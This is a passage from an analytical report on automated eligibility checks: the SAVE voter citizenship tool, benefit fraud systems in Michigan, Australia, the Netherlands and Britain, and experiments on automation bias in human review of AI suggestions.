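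DHS's count of 2,549 included many people whom Georgia's own check had already kept off the list. Most of the 2,549 are not among the state's 8.1 million registered voters, so dividing one by the other, which gives about 0.03%, does not measure the share of registered voters who are ineligible. To count ineligible registered voters, an office has to leave out applicants.

### The Bipartisan Policy Center study

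The Bipartisan Policy Center, where Friedman and Orey work, published a study of SAVE in December 2026. It covers four jurisdictions for which the researchers had detailed data on what happened after SAVE flagged someone. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reports that 22% of the people flagged there turned out to be U.S. citizens.

Nissenbaum (2026) wrote in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* that SAVE had misidentified "at least one in five American voters" in those places. Read literally, this would mean that SAVE wrongly flagged a fifth of the electorate, but DHS had flagged only about 25,000 of 60 million records. If 22% of those flags were wrong, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 5,500 citizens, or one for every 11,000 records.

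Defenders can therefore truthfully say that the system almost never flags a citizen, and critics that its flags are often wrong. As in the earlier example, though, the error rate is much higher among naturalised citizens than the average.

The Center concluded that SAVE "performs poorly" as the sole arbiter of citizenship but is valuable as an initial screen. Its precision of 78% supports the same conclusion. At that rate, SAVE flags about 3.5 noncitizens for every citizen it flags wrongly, so removing everyone it flags makes sense only if one considers a wrongful removal less than 3.5 times as bad as a missed ineligible registration. But a list with that precision is a good starting point for an official's review. In Texas, SAVE reduced 18 million records to 2,724 across 177 counties. That is an average of about 15 per county, few enough that it is hard to argue a county lacks the time to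 check them.

The 22% comes from four jurisdictions with good data and is not a national estimate. These jurisdictions may check flags more carefully than most, and their results depend partly on whether they searched before or after USCIS added passport records. The true share of citizens could be higher if some eligible people never answered a letter.

### The government's accuracy figures

The accuracy rate of about 98% that USCIS reports for SAVE measures something different from the Center's 22%. The Washington Times reports that the official rate is how often USCIS employees reach the right answer when they check a case by hand. That rate fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, and the agency lowered its target from 99% to 97%. USCIS told Congress that cases had become more complex and that it had lost many experienced employees.

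The rate covers only what employees decide after the automated search, so it does not measure precision. It also cannot be the share of all voter records that SAVE classifies correctly, because an error rate of 2% on 60 million records would produce 1.2 million mistakes, almost 50 times the number of names DHS flagged. The Washington Times describes manual checks as the normal next step when SAVE flags someone who claims to be a citizen. But if DHS's privacy assessment is right that searches by Social Security number do not allow further review, most voters on an uploaded list never received the manual check that the rate describes.

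EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, raised a related objection when the federal housing department cited an accuracy statistic for SAVE in a proposed rule. It argues that the statistic is unrelated to how well SAVE verifies U.S. citizenship, and that the department provided no data on this. Twelve Democratic secretaries of state made the same complaint about voter checks in December 2025.

To estimate precision, the share of flags that are correct, USCIS would need to check a random sample of flagged people, including those who ignore letters. Checking a sample of people SAVE had confirmed as citizens would show how many noncitizens it misses. The 98% figure measures neither, and a manager who used it as an objective could meet the target while most of the flags sent to counties were wrong.

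### Barring voters first or checking first

| | Missouri | Texas | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the state ran through SAVE | About 6,000 people it had reason to doubt | Its whole list | 71,256 people whom licence records had not confirmed |
| First step after a flag | Counties were to bar the voter temporarily | Counties were to investigate or write | State staff reviewed the record |
| If the voter did not reply | The state planned to allow 90 days | Cancellation after 30 days | A federal-only ballot, or removal for probable noncitizens |

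Missouri chose whom to check more carefully than Texas did, which should have raised the share of noncitizens among those checked and therefore the precision of its flags. In early November 2025, USCIS warned the state that some of the people it had flagged were citizens and sent corrected results. The secretary of state's office then sent lists to the counties and promised to verify them, but told the counties to bar everyone listed from voting in the meantime.

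Clerks quickly recognised neighbours and colleagues among those listed. In Boone County, Brianna Lennon found the initials of one of her staff on the second person's registration form, because the employee had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony. On its lawyer's advice, the St. Louis election board refused to change anyone's status. About 70 clerks from both parties complained to the speaker of the Missouri House.

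In January 2026 the state sent out shorter lists and told counties to restore the voters it had wrongly included. Boone County's list fell from 74 names to 33, and St. Louis County's from 691 to 133. Across the two counties, the state dropped 599 of the 765 people it had ordered officials to bar, or 78%. The remaining 166 were still only suspected noncitizens. No federal general election took place in those two months, but the same order in October of an election year could have kept eligible people from voting. When reporters asked Denny Hoskins, Missouri's secretary of state, whether it was a problem to bar voters before verifying the flags, he called it a "good point."

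Texas did not order counties to bar anyone immediately, but it did little checking of its own. Its agreement with USCIS required "additional verification" of anyone SAVE had not identified as a citizen. The state left this work to the counties and, according to The Fulcrum, did not first compare the 2,724 names with driver's licence records. Texans who register while getting a licence are supposed to show proof of citizenship, so those records could have settled many cases. Potter County asked the licence agency about nine flagged voters and learned that three had proof on file.

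Many other counties simply sent letters. If a voter does not answer within 30 days, Texas law requires officials to cancel the registration, but a voter who later shows proof of citizenship can be reinstated immediately. Nel has a passport, but he didn't want to send a copy and had not yet visited the office when the deadline passed. Some officials were more cautious. Dee Wilcher, a clerk in Anderson County, told ProPublica and the Tribune that she gave voters many chances before removing them.

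The *Utah Voter Registration Citizenship Review* (2026), from the Utah Lieutenant Governor's Office, describes how the state began by trying to confirm that people were citizens. Licence data confirmed the citizenship of 1,995,829 of the state's 2,069,640 registered voters. Staff then ran most of the others through SAVE, which confirmed another 62,339. SAVE could not confirm the citizenship of 8,917 people, and another 2,514 had missing or badly formatted Social Security digits.

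State employees reviewed these 11,431 records by hand, rechecking the licence data, comparing names and birthdates to find typing errors, and reading the original registration forms. Clerks had already removed 689 of the people through ordinary list maintenance. The staff confirmed 5,659 more as citizens and found 27 noncitizens and 25 probable ones. A state that assumed people were noncitizens whenever SAVE couldn't confirm their citizenship would have accused thousands of citizens.

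Utah's review covered more than two million voters but checked only about 3% of them in SAVE, so its results don't show how SAVE would perform on a whole voter list. They also can't show how many noncitizens the review missed, because anyone whom the licence agency had wrongly recorded as a citizen was never checked in SAVE. Utah's main conclusion was that the agency's records and SAVE were both reliable for confirming citizenship but not, without other evidence, for showing that someone was a noncitizen.

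Six of the 27 noncitizens confirmed by the manual review had no match in SAVE. Fourteen of the 27 had ticked "No" beside the citizenship statement when they applied, so staff should not have registered them. In January, before the review was finished, Utah had confirmed only one noncitizen, so early reports that used this figure understated the final result.

Checking first still left another 5,007 people unconfirmed. SAVE found no match for 5,001 of them. More than half of the 5,007, 2,936 people, had given a US birthplace, and 4,165 had voted before. About 2,000 of the records dated from more than 20 years ago, when Utah did not require a licence or Social Security number. Under a 2026 state law, these voters must prove their citizenship or receive a ballot with only federal races. This does less harm than cancelling their registrations, but an eligible voter who misses the letter still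 cannot vote for governor or a state legislator.

### A quota for federal reviewers

Some federal employees may have had an objective that discouraged careful review. In September 2026, an anonymous whistleblower made allegations about an "Unlawful Voter Initiative" at USCIS. California's Democratic senators, Alex Padilla and Adam Schiff, described the allegations in a letter to the state's attorney general (Office of Senator Padilla, 2026).

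According to the letter, USCIS diverted officers from its fraud detection directorate in late August and trained them with a single video. Each officer then had to investigate 40 people a day at about 12 minutes each, which fills an eight-hour day with no breaks. Managers tracked the officers' output and tried to finish by 12 September. The letter describes a California voter file of uncertain origin that DHS had supplied, but doesn't say that the names came from SAVE.

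Twelve minutes is far more than West Bengal's officers had for each notice, and may be enough to look up a clear naturalisation record. But under a daily quota, officers get credit for finishing cases and none for spending an hour finding the document that clears someone. The whistleblower also alleges that officers had to accept the file's voting dates as accurate and use them to create law enforcement records, although the training materials acknowledged that the data included "a lot of U.S. citizens." More time would not make human review useful if officers cannot question the data.

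These remain allegations. The letter gives the whistleblower's account without a response from DHS, and both senators already opposed the administration's search for noncitizen voters. In a separate account of similar pressure on prosecutors, Fifield (2026) reports that a Justice Department appointee told the U.S. attorney's office in Minnesota that it could not decline noncitizen voting cases without approval from above. By late March, investigators had subpoenaed records on about 130 people, but only one person had been referred for prosecution. A prosecutor who needs permission to drop a case, but not to pursue one, has much the same incentive as the officer in West Bengal who served a notice for every discrepancy.

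### The June and September rulings

In June 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked the 2025 changes to SAVE in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that the lower court had found a violation of federal privacy protections. According to Groves, another federal judge had issued a conflicting ruling. On 25 September the Supreme Court allowed states to use the expanded system again.

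The Supreme Court ruled 39 days before the midterm elections, inside the 90-day period when federal law bans systematic voter removals. Three days later, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported that the administration's efforts had produced no purges large enough to meaningfully affect the midterms, and that election experts expected the ruling to have little immediate effect. Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, agreed that the ruling was unlikely to change election administration much and thought it might be "a small win" for voter lists.

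The effect could be larger in a later election. If the Supreme Court decides in *RNC v. Mi Familia Vota* that the 90-day limit does not cover noncitizens, a state could upload its whole voter list in October and write to everyone whom SAVE flags. A naturalised citizen might then have only days to find their naturalisation certificate.

### The case for using SAVE

Defenders point out that SAVE does find people who should not be registered. *7 States Uncovered Noncitizen Voter Registrations as SAVE Act Debate Heightens* (Lucas, 2026), published in the conservative Daily Signal, reports that at least seven states identified noncitizens on their lists in the first months of 2026. Correcting these records can also protect noncitizens whom a clerk registered by mistake, as in Oregon.

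The number of noncitizens registered to vote nationally is disputed. Senator Mike Lee of Utah estimates at least tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands. Extending the January rate of referrals to all 174 million registered voters gives about 35,000, and the March rate of flags gives about 73,000. The lower end of Lee's estimate is possible if most flags are right and the remaining states resemble those that used SAVE. The total could reach hundreds of thousands only if SAVE misses most noncitizens, and no one has measured how many it misses. These figures count people registered, far fewer of whom have voted.

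SAVE can also find errors in other records. On the website of Yavapai County, Arizona, an election official describes active voters whose motor vehicle records appeared to change to "non-citizen" without notice to the office. The official then ran the county's whole voter list through SAVE to investigate. By March, DHS had also counted more than 330,000 voters whom SAVE identified as dead, about 13 for every suspected noncitizen. These flags should be more precise than the noncitizen flags because death is a much more common reason for ineligibility.

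The Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025) makes a stronger argument for the system, which is that offices could confirm citizenship without asking anyone for a passport or birth certificate if government data were accurate. Utah's review supports this, since SAVE cleared 87% of the people whose records the state submitted, and those people didn't have to do anything. Even the secretaries of state who opposed the expansion wrote that they would welcome reliable tools for list maintenance.

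Others think the error rate is acceptable. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, which supports wider use of SAVE, told The Washington Times that she was "pretty happy" with 98% for a government programme. She wants tax records and more state data added to the system, which could correct some outdated entries, as the passport records did. But 98% is the rate for manual checks, so it is no reason to be satisfied with the flags themselves.

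Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, acknowledges that the system cannot always find the latest information on people born abroad. He argues that USCIS only provides a tool and that each state decides what to do when it cannot confirm a voter's citizenship. This defence is fair for removals, since Missouri and Utah used the same service and Missouri itself decided to order voters barred before checking.

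Broderick has also said that when SAVE flags voters as noncitizens, DHS receives their names for possible criminal investigation. A state's promise to check every flag before it writes to a voter is a weaker defence here, because by then DHS may already have the name of a citizen whose Social Security record is outdated. A wrong flag can therefore harm someone who never loses a vote, and an election office should consider that risk before uploading its whole list.

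## Benefits-eligibility systems that failed

Many agencies that used SAVE for benefits were skipping its main safeguard long before states uploaded their voter lists. When the automated search couldn't establish a person's immigration status, SAVE prompted the agency to request additional verification, a manual check by USCIS employees. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits* (2017) that SAVE issued 14.1 million of these prompts in fiscal years 2012 to 2016, and that agencies did not request the check in 8.46 million cases, or 60%.

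A skipped check was not always an error, because some applicants withdrew and some agencies settled the matter with other documents. But in an average year about one agency in seven skipped the additional check every time SAVE prompted it, and in 2016 two county election offices were among those that skipped it at least 98% of the time. Inconsistent instructions were partly to blame. In its guide, USCIS told agencies in one place that they "must" request the check and in another that it "may" be necessary, and it had no way of ensuring that staff took the training that explained it. Of 40 agencies USCIS monitored over three years, only four improved.

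An office that relies on a second check to catch its mistakes should therefore find out how often staff actually carry it out.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and impose penalties, with no human involvement in many decisions. The state wanted MiDAS to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan (2024). According to the Sixth Circuit's federal appeals ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the agency wanted software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible. MiDAS could have raised revenue and saved staff time even while accusing innocent people.

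The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* explains how a discrepancy became a fraud finding:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency, and raised a flag if they differed.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. If no answer came within 14 days, or 10 for people who had chosen electronic messages, the agency's rules required a finding of deliberate fraud. Certain answers had the same result, even from someone who indicated that the mistake was unintentional.
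4. MiDAS demanded the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, the agency took the money from tax refunds and then from wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way of assessing, so the agency used unanswered questionnaires and ticked boxes as proxies for it. The agency had replaced an older questionnaire with one that did not warn people that failing to answer would count as fraud.

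Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she had little reason to check by then. She admitted deleting the agency's emails. A year after the questionnaire, MiDAS billed her $7,095 for benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

Many of the discrepancies came from averaging. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week. When the agency had no weekly figures, it spread the quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging assigns her $600 a week for the whole quarter, so she appears to have hidden $4,200 in wages while unemployed. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals among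 the partly human decisions that officials had re-examined by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

Claimants could also cause a mismatch by averaging their pay. Northern Express, a regional newspaper, describes a woman whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment to report a weekly income, while her employer reported what she had earned each week. She needed a year and a half to clear her name.

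| Review of fraud findings | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
| Fully automatic, final review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final review | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from the first batch, in which the state overturned 20,965 findings (Associated Press, 2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final rates. If the final total includes the first batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining automatic findings.

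These rates measure mistaken findings of fraud, not of overpayment. The agency maintains that most people in the reversed cases had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, admitted reporting the wrong wages and said it was an accident. MiDAS may therefore have been much better at finding overpayments than the 85% suggests, but the state used it to punish people for fraud, and its fraud findings were nearly always wrong.

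The lower rate for cases with an investigator suggests that investigators helped, but it doesn't show how much, because the agency didn't assign cases at random and investigators may have received stronger ones. The staff who decided cases also applied the same rules as the software, including the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a person made the decision. An employee opened three fraud cases against Mendyk, but the agency's log lists the software as the decision-maker in each. The software moved each case through its final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A witness for the agency still concluded that an examiner had made the decisions.

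CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had also recommended to the agency that examiners review the software's proposed decisions but need a manager's approval to decide differently. This would have discouraged examiners from disagreeing with the software. The firm urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh, though that hesitation may have been one of the few protections claimants had.

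Michigan has since banned fraud findings that rest only on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

### Robodebt and averaged income

Australia's nationwide Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, wrongly used average income to check benefit payments. The government compared tax office records with the income people had declared while receiving benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a total for the year or for a period of employment. If people did not supply payslips, the system spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

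In a simplified, invented case, a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, loses his job, and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar he earns above A$150 in a fortnight. He earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| While he was on the benefit | What happened | After averaging |
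|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$425 |
| Entitlement per fortnight | A$600 | A$175 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

The man told the truth, the tax office's total is correct, and the system matched the right two records. The debt comes entirely from the assumption that he earned the same amount all year. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but those who claim unemployment benefits for part of a year rarely have steady earnings.

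Before Robodebt, officials who noticed a discrepancy usually sought evidence from the employer before demanding money. Robodebt required the person to explain the discrepancy, sometimes years later, and used the averaged figure if they couldn't. Someone whose former employer had closed might be unable to get payslips.

The government had already counted the expected repayments as savings in its 2015 budget, so officials had a forecast to meet before they knew how many of the debts were real. Any serious check on the averaging would have made that forecast harder to meet. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation. When Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government conceded that averaging alone could not establish it. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

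### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance, and parents had to cover part of the childcare cost themselves. From 2013, the authority used a statistical model trained on past cases to score applications by the risk that they contained an error, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The penalties imposed on parents did as much harm as the risk scoring.

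Such a model can reinforce its own bias. If officials examine foreign parents more often, they will find more of those parents' mistakes. A model that learns from these results will then give foreign parents even higher scores.

Once officials found a problem, an all-or-nothing rule applied. A parent who had not paid her full share, or couldn't document it, could lose the entire year's benefit. Suppose she received €12,000 and paid €200 too little of her share. A proportionate penalty might have cost her about €200, but under this rule she owed €12,000. The authority also denied ordinary repayment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of these families in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

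The example also shows that a safe threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as on the model. The all-or-nothing rule made a mistaken finding 60 times as costly without changing any of the model's scores. Even an accurate model, with a cut-off suited to a €200 correction, would still have put far too many people at risk of a €12,000 debt.

### Child benefit and missing return journeys

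Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most people stop qualifying if they move abroad, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it can keep paying someone who left years ago. HMRC used international travel records from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to find these people.

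The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains how ordinary trips looked like emigration. The records came mainly from details that airlines submit before departure, so they showed who planned to travel but not always who did. They also left out ferries and trains. A mother who flew to France and came home by ferry had a record of her outward journey but not of her return. If she appeared to have been away for 12 weeks or more, the search flagged her. Families who flew from Northern Ireland and came back through Dublin and across the land border had the same gap in their records. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

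HMRC knew that the travel data were unreliable on their own. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff searched payroll records for signs that a person was still working in Britain and removed 13% of the matches. HMRC then stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 people and asked them for evidence, and 61% of them were ineligible.

When the scheme expanded in August 2025, the experienced staff were not available, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC made this decision at a working-level meeting, without formally assessing the risk. The Home Office's search also covered five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the expansion had begun.

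By October, HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants, who had a month to prove that they lived in Britain. Those who had travelled to other European countries received a 14-page form with 73 questions. HMRC told the auditors that a member of staff, not an automated system, had decided on each suspension. An office can truthfully say that a person approved every action even if that person had no better evidence than the software used.

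HMRC's chief executive gave Parliament the latest counts in a letter of 2 September (Marks, 2026). As of 27 July, HMRC had found about 14,400 of these claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 cases still open, so about 39% of the flags were correct. In Northern Ireland, only 82 of 826 (10%) were correct.

Even the 39% partly reflects claimants' failure to reply. In January, about 5,600 cases remained open because the claimants had not responded to letters or calls, and HMRC deemed them to have left the country, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). Over the next month, according to Marks's letter, the number of people found ineligible rose by 4,600 and the number found eligible by only 600. So perhaps half of the 9,300 findings of ineligibility were based on a lack of response. Many of these people probably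 had emigrated, since a letter to an old British address might never reach them. But the number found ineligible has fallen by about 300 since March, as some people successfully challenged their decisions.

The 14,400 may also include mistakes. After the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably made the checks easier to pass.

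HMRC had assumed the scheme would save £128 million in its first year by identifying 20,475 ineligible claims. It estimates that the first 23,794 cases saved £60 million. Staff tracked the losses they prevented and the number of ineligible claims, but they had no direct measure of what happened to eligible families. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long, on average, these families waited for their money.

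Wrongful suspensions did not add to the scheme's savings, because HMRC had to repay everything it withheld from eligible families. Even with the payroll check, the pilot led HMRC to forecast savings of £14 for every £1 spent. The restarted scheme checks payroll records first, includes ferry and rail journeys, and gives people a month to respond before it stops their payments. By late July, HMRC had closed about 650 of its 4,100 new cases and found people ineligible in almost half of those 650. The final share could be higher, because cases involving eligible people mostly closed first in 2025.

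The savings forecast still influences whom HMRC investigates. Marks expects savings to fall short of the original £350 million and is working with the Home Office to make up some of the shortfall, partly by searching a longer period. The unplanned five-year search in 2025 increased the risk of catching parents whose children were born after the supposed absence. Marks promises a safeguard against this.

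### The pattern in the failures

| | What did not match | What the agency concluded | If the person sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Two reports of wages | Deliberate fraud | Fraud finding and penalty |
| Australia | Annual and fortnightly income | Overpayment | The averaged figure stood |
| Netherlands | Childcare costs and proof of payment | No right to the benefit | Repayment of the full year |
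| Britain | An outward flight and no return | Emigration | Payments ended |

Each discrepancy was a good reason to ask the person about it. But the agencies set a default answer in advance and used it unless the person supplied a better one. The people least able to reply were often those who had moved, lost their papers or stopped reading the agency's messages.

Savings targets made the problem worse in different ways. HMRC gained nothing in the end from stopping an eligible family's payments, so counting net savings accurately would have encouraged more checking. Michigan could collect several times the disputed benefit on a false finding unless the person got it overturned. An election office that measures success by the number of names removed has an incentive closer to Michigan's, because every unnoticed wrongful removal adds to the total.

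Appeals did little to expose these errors. In Michigan, only 4,955 of about 67,700 fraud cases, or 7%, went through an appeal. The agency reversed about 70% of the unappealed cases when it reviewed them, so the small number of appeals was not a sign of accuracy. Many people found out about the finding only after the deadline, and the notices did not tell people that they could appeal late if they had a good reason.

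Complaints were also a poor measure in Britain. Total complaints to HMRC about Child Benefit did not rise during the worst weeks, although calls from the affected families rose sharply. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. It cites these low figures in its defence, but they mostly reflect how few of the 14,400 eligible claimants pursued a claim.

Agencies still have reason to compare records. HMRC loses an estimated £270 million a year to error and fraud in Child Benefit, and it argues that the alternative to targeted enquiries is to make every family prove its eligibility regularly. That would burden millions of people to spare a few thousand. The National Audit Office agrees that HMRC should keep trying new methods, with better control of the risks. The pilot supports this view, because a fairly simple check of payroll records cleared hundreds of people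 before HMRC had contacted them or stopped their payments.

### How far the comparison with voting holds

The usual objection to comparing benefits with voting is that an agency can repay money, but an election office can't restore a lost vote after the count. For example, Michigan set out to refund more than $20.8 million, and HMRC backdated the payments it had withheld. For this reason alone, election offices should require stronger evidence than benefits agencies before they act.

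However, repayment often comes too late to undo the harm. Cahoo and Mendyk filed for bankruptcy while the agency was pursuing them, and people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan. Benefits also pay for food and rent. A British family with two children would lose £44.95 a week at current rates, and an unemployed person may lose their entire income. Missing an election doesn't leave anyone unable to eat, so for many people a wrongly stopped benefit is worse than a wrongly cancelled registration.

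Election offices can sometimes correct their mistakes faster than HMRC did. In a state with election-day registration, a voter who learns at the polling place that they were wrongly removed from the rolls may be able to register again and vote within the hour. HMRC had resolved only 76% of the eligible families' cases by mid-November, about a month after the problems became clear, and 93% by the end of December. But voters in most states can't count on a same-day correction, and it doesn't help someone who hears about the removal and stays home.

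People also notice the two errors at different times. A family can see that a payment has not arrived. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the scheme between August and February, and it began changing the process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. A voter whose registration disappears in April may see no effect until the autumn. An election office could make the same mistake as HMRC, receive hardly any calls for six months and then hear from everyone on one day. It has to look for errors itself because it can't rely on the public to warn it in time.

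An unanswered letter is weaker evidence that someone has moved when it concerns voter registration than when it concerns benefits. A parent who is losing money every week has a strong motive to reply, so her silence suggests that she may really have moved, but a voter loses nothing that week by ignoring a letter. Most of the voters whom Wisconsin wrongly flagged as movers never returned the postcard they were sent.

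Ineligibility is also much rarer in some voter checks. HMRC's pilot found 2,245 ineligible claimants in a random sample of 200,000, or about 1.1%. Utah's review of about two million registered voters found 52 confirmed or probable noncitizens, a rate more than 400 times lower, though neither search would have found everyone. The travel data in HMRC's pilot wrongly matched about 1% of eligible claimants. A citizenship check with that error rate would have flagged about 20,000 of Utah's eligible voters to find those 52 people.

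HMRC loses more money every week it keeps paying someone who has emigrated. That is the best argument for stopping payments before the facts are clear, but HMRC still now waits a month for a reply. An election office that finds a doubtful entry a year before an election loses nothing comparable by keeping the voter on the list while it investigates.

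## Experiments on human review

HMRC says staff decided on every Child Benefit suspension, yet about 60% of the suspensions were wrong. Records like these show that human review can fail, but they rarely show how many errors the reviewers missed. In an experiment, researchers plant the errors themselves, so they can count how many the participants catch.

### Wrong advice to skilled people

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The clearest estimate of it in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when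 the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Checking whether someone qualifies for a benefit is closer to list maintenance. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules and was told not to look anything up. Thirty-one worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

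The advice helped on average. Caseworkers got 49% of the questions right alone, 57% with the worst chatbots and 76% with the best. But the average conceals what happened when the chatbot was wrong. On 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, they gave the right answer this often:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
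| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Wrong advice lowered caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions, which most of them could answer without help. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain.

Based on the bottom row, suggestions would raise average accuracy on these questions only if more than about 36% of them were right. If people reviewing voter flags behaved the same way, a list with 18% precision, like the one in the earlier example, would make them less accurate than they would be without it.

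The caseworkers' estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04), and they reported following about 70% of suggestions whatever the quality. They also rejected good advice, getting only 65% of hard questions right with a chatbot that was never wrong. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore just replace errors from following bad advice with errors from rejecting good advice.

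Some errors are also much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) hired 2,784 people online to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. Someone reviewing voter flags may likewise notice that two birthdates differ, but not know the rule that made Anthony Nel a citizen.

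### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

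In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a larger test they ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. About a third decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

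Participants followed the two systems equally often, and neither very closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, so the researchers describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the discriminatory advice still changed the outcome. People deciding alone favoured women, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. A high rate of rejected advice is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are correcting a system's bias. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

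The participants had a financial reason to follow the generic, discriminatory AI, because it predicted applicants' performance better than the fair one and they earned more if the applicants they chose performed well. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. An election office with a target for removals could create a similar conflict for its reviewers.

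None of these participants reviewed voters, so it is unclear whether election staff would look less carefully at flags on people with foreign-sounding names. An office could find out by giving different reviewers the same wrong flag and changing only the voter's name.

### Signatures on mail ballots

Election officials already make many judgements of this kind when they check mail ballots. The voter signs the return envelope, and the office compares that signature with the ones on file. Software can measure features such as slant, proportions and the shape of strokes, and give each pair a similarity score. In one arrangement, the software accepts envelopes that score above a cut-off and sends the rest to staff. A higher cut-off lets fewer forgeries through unseen, but staff then examine more genuine signatures and have more chances to reject them.

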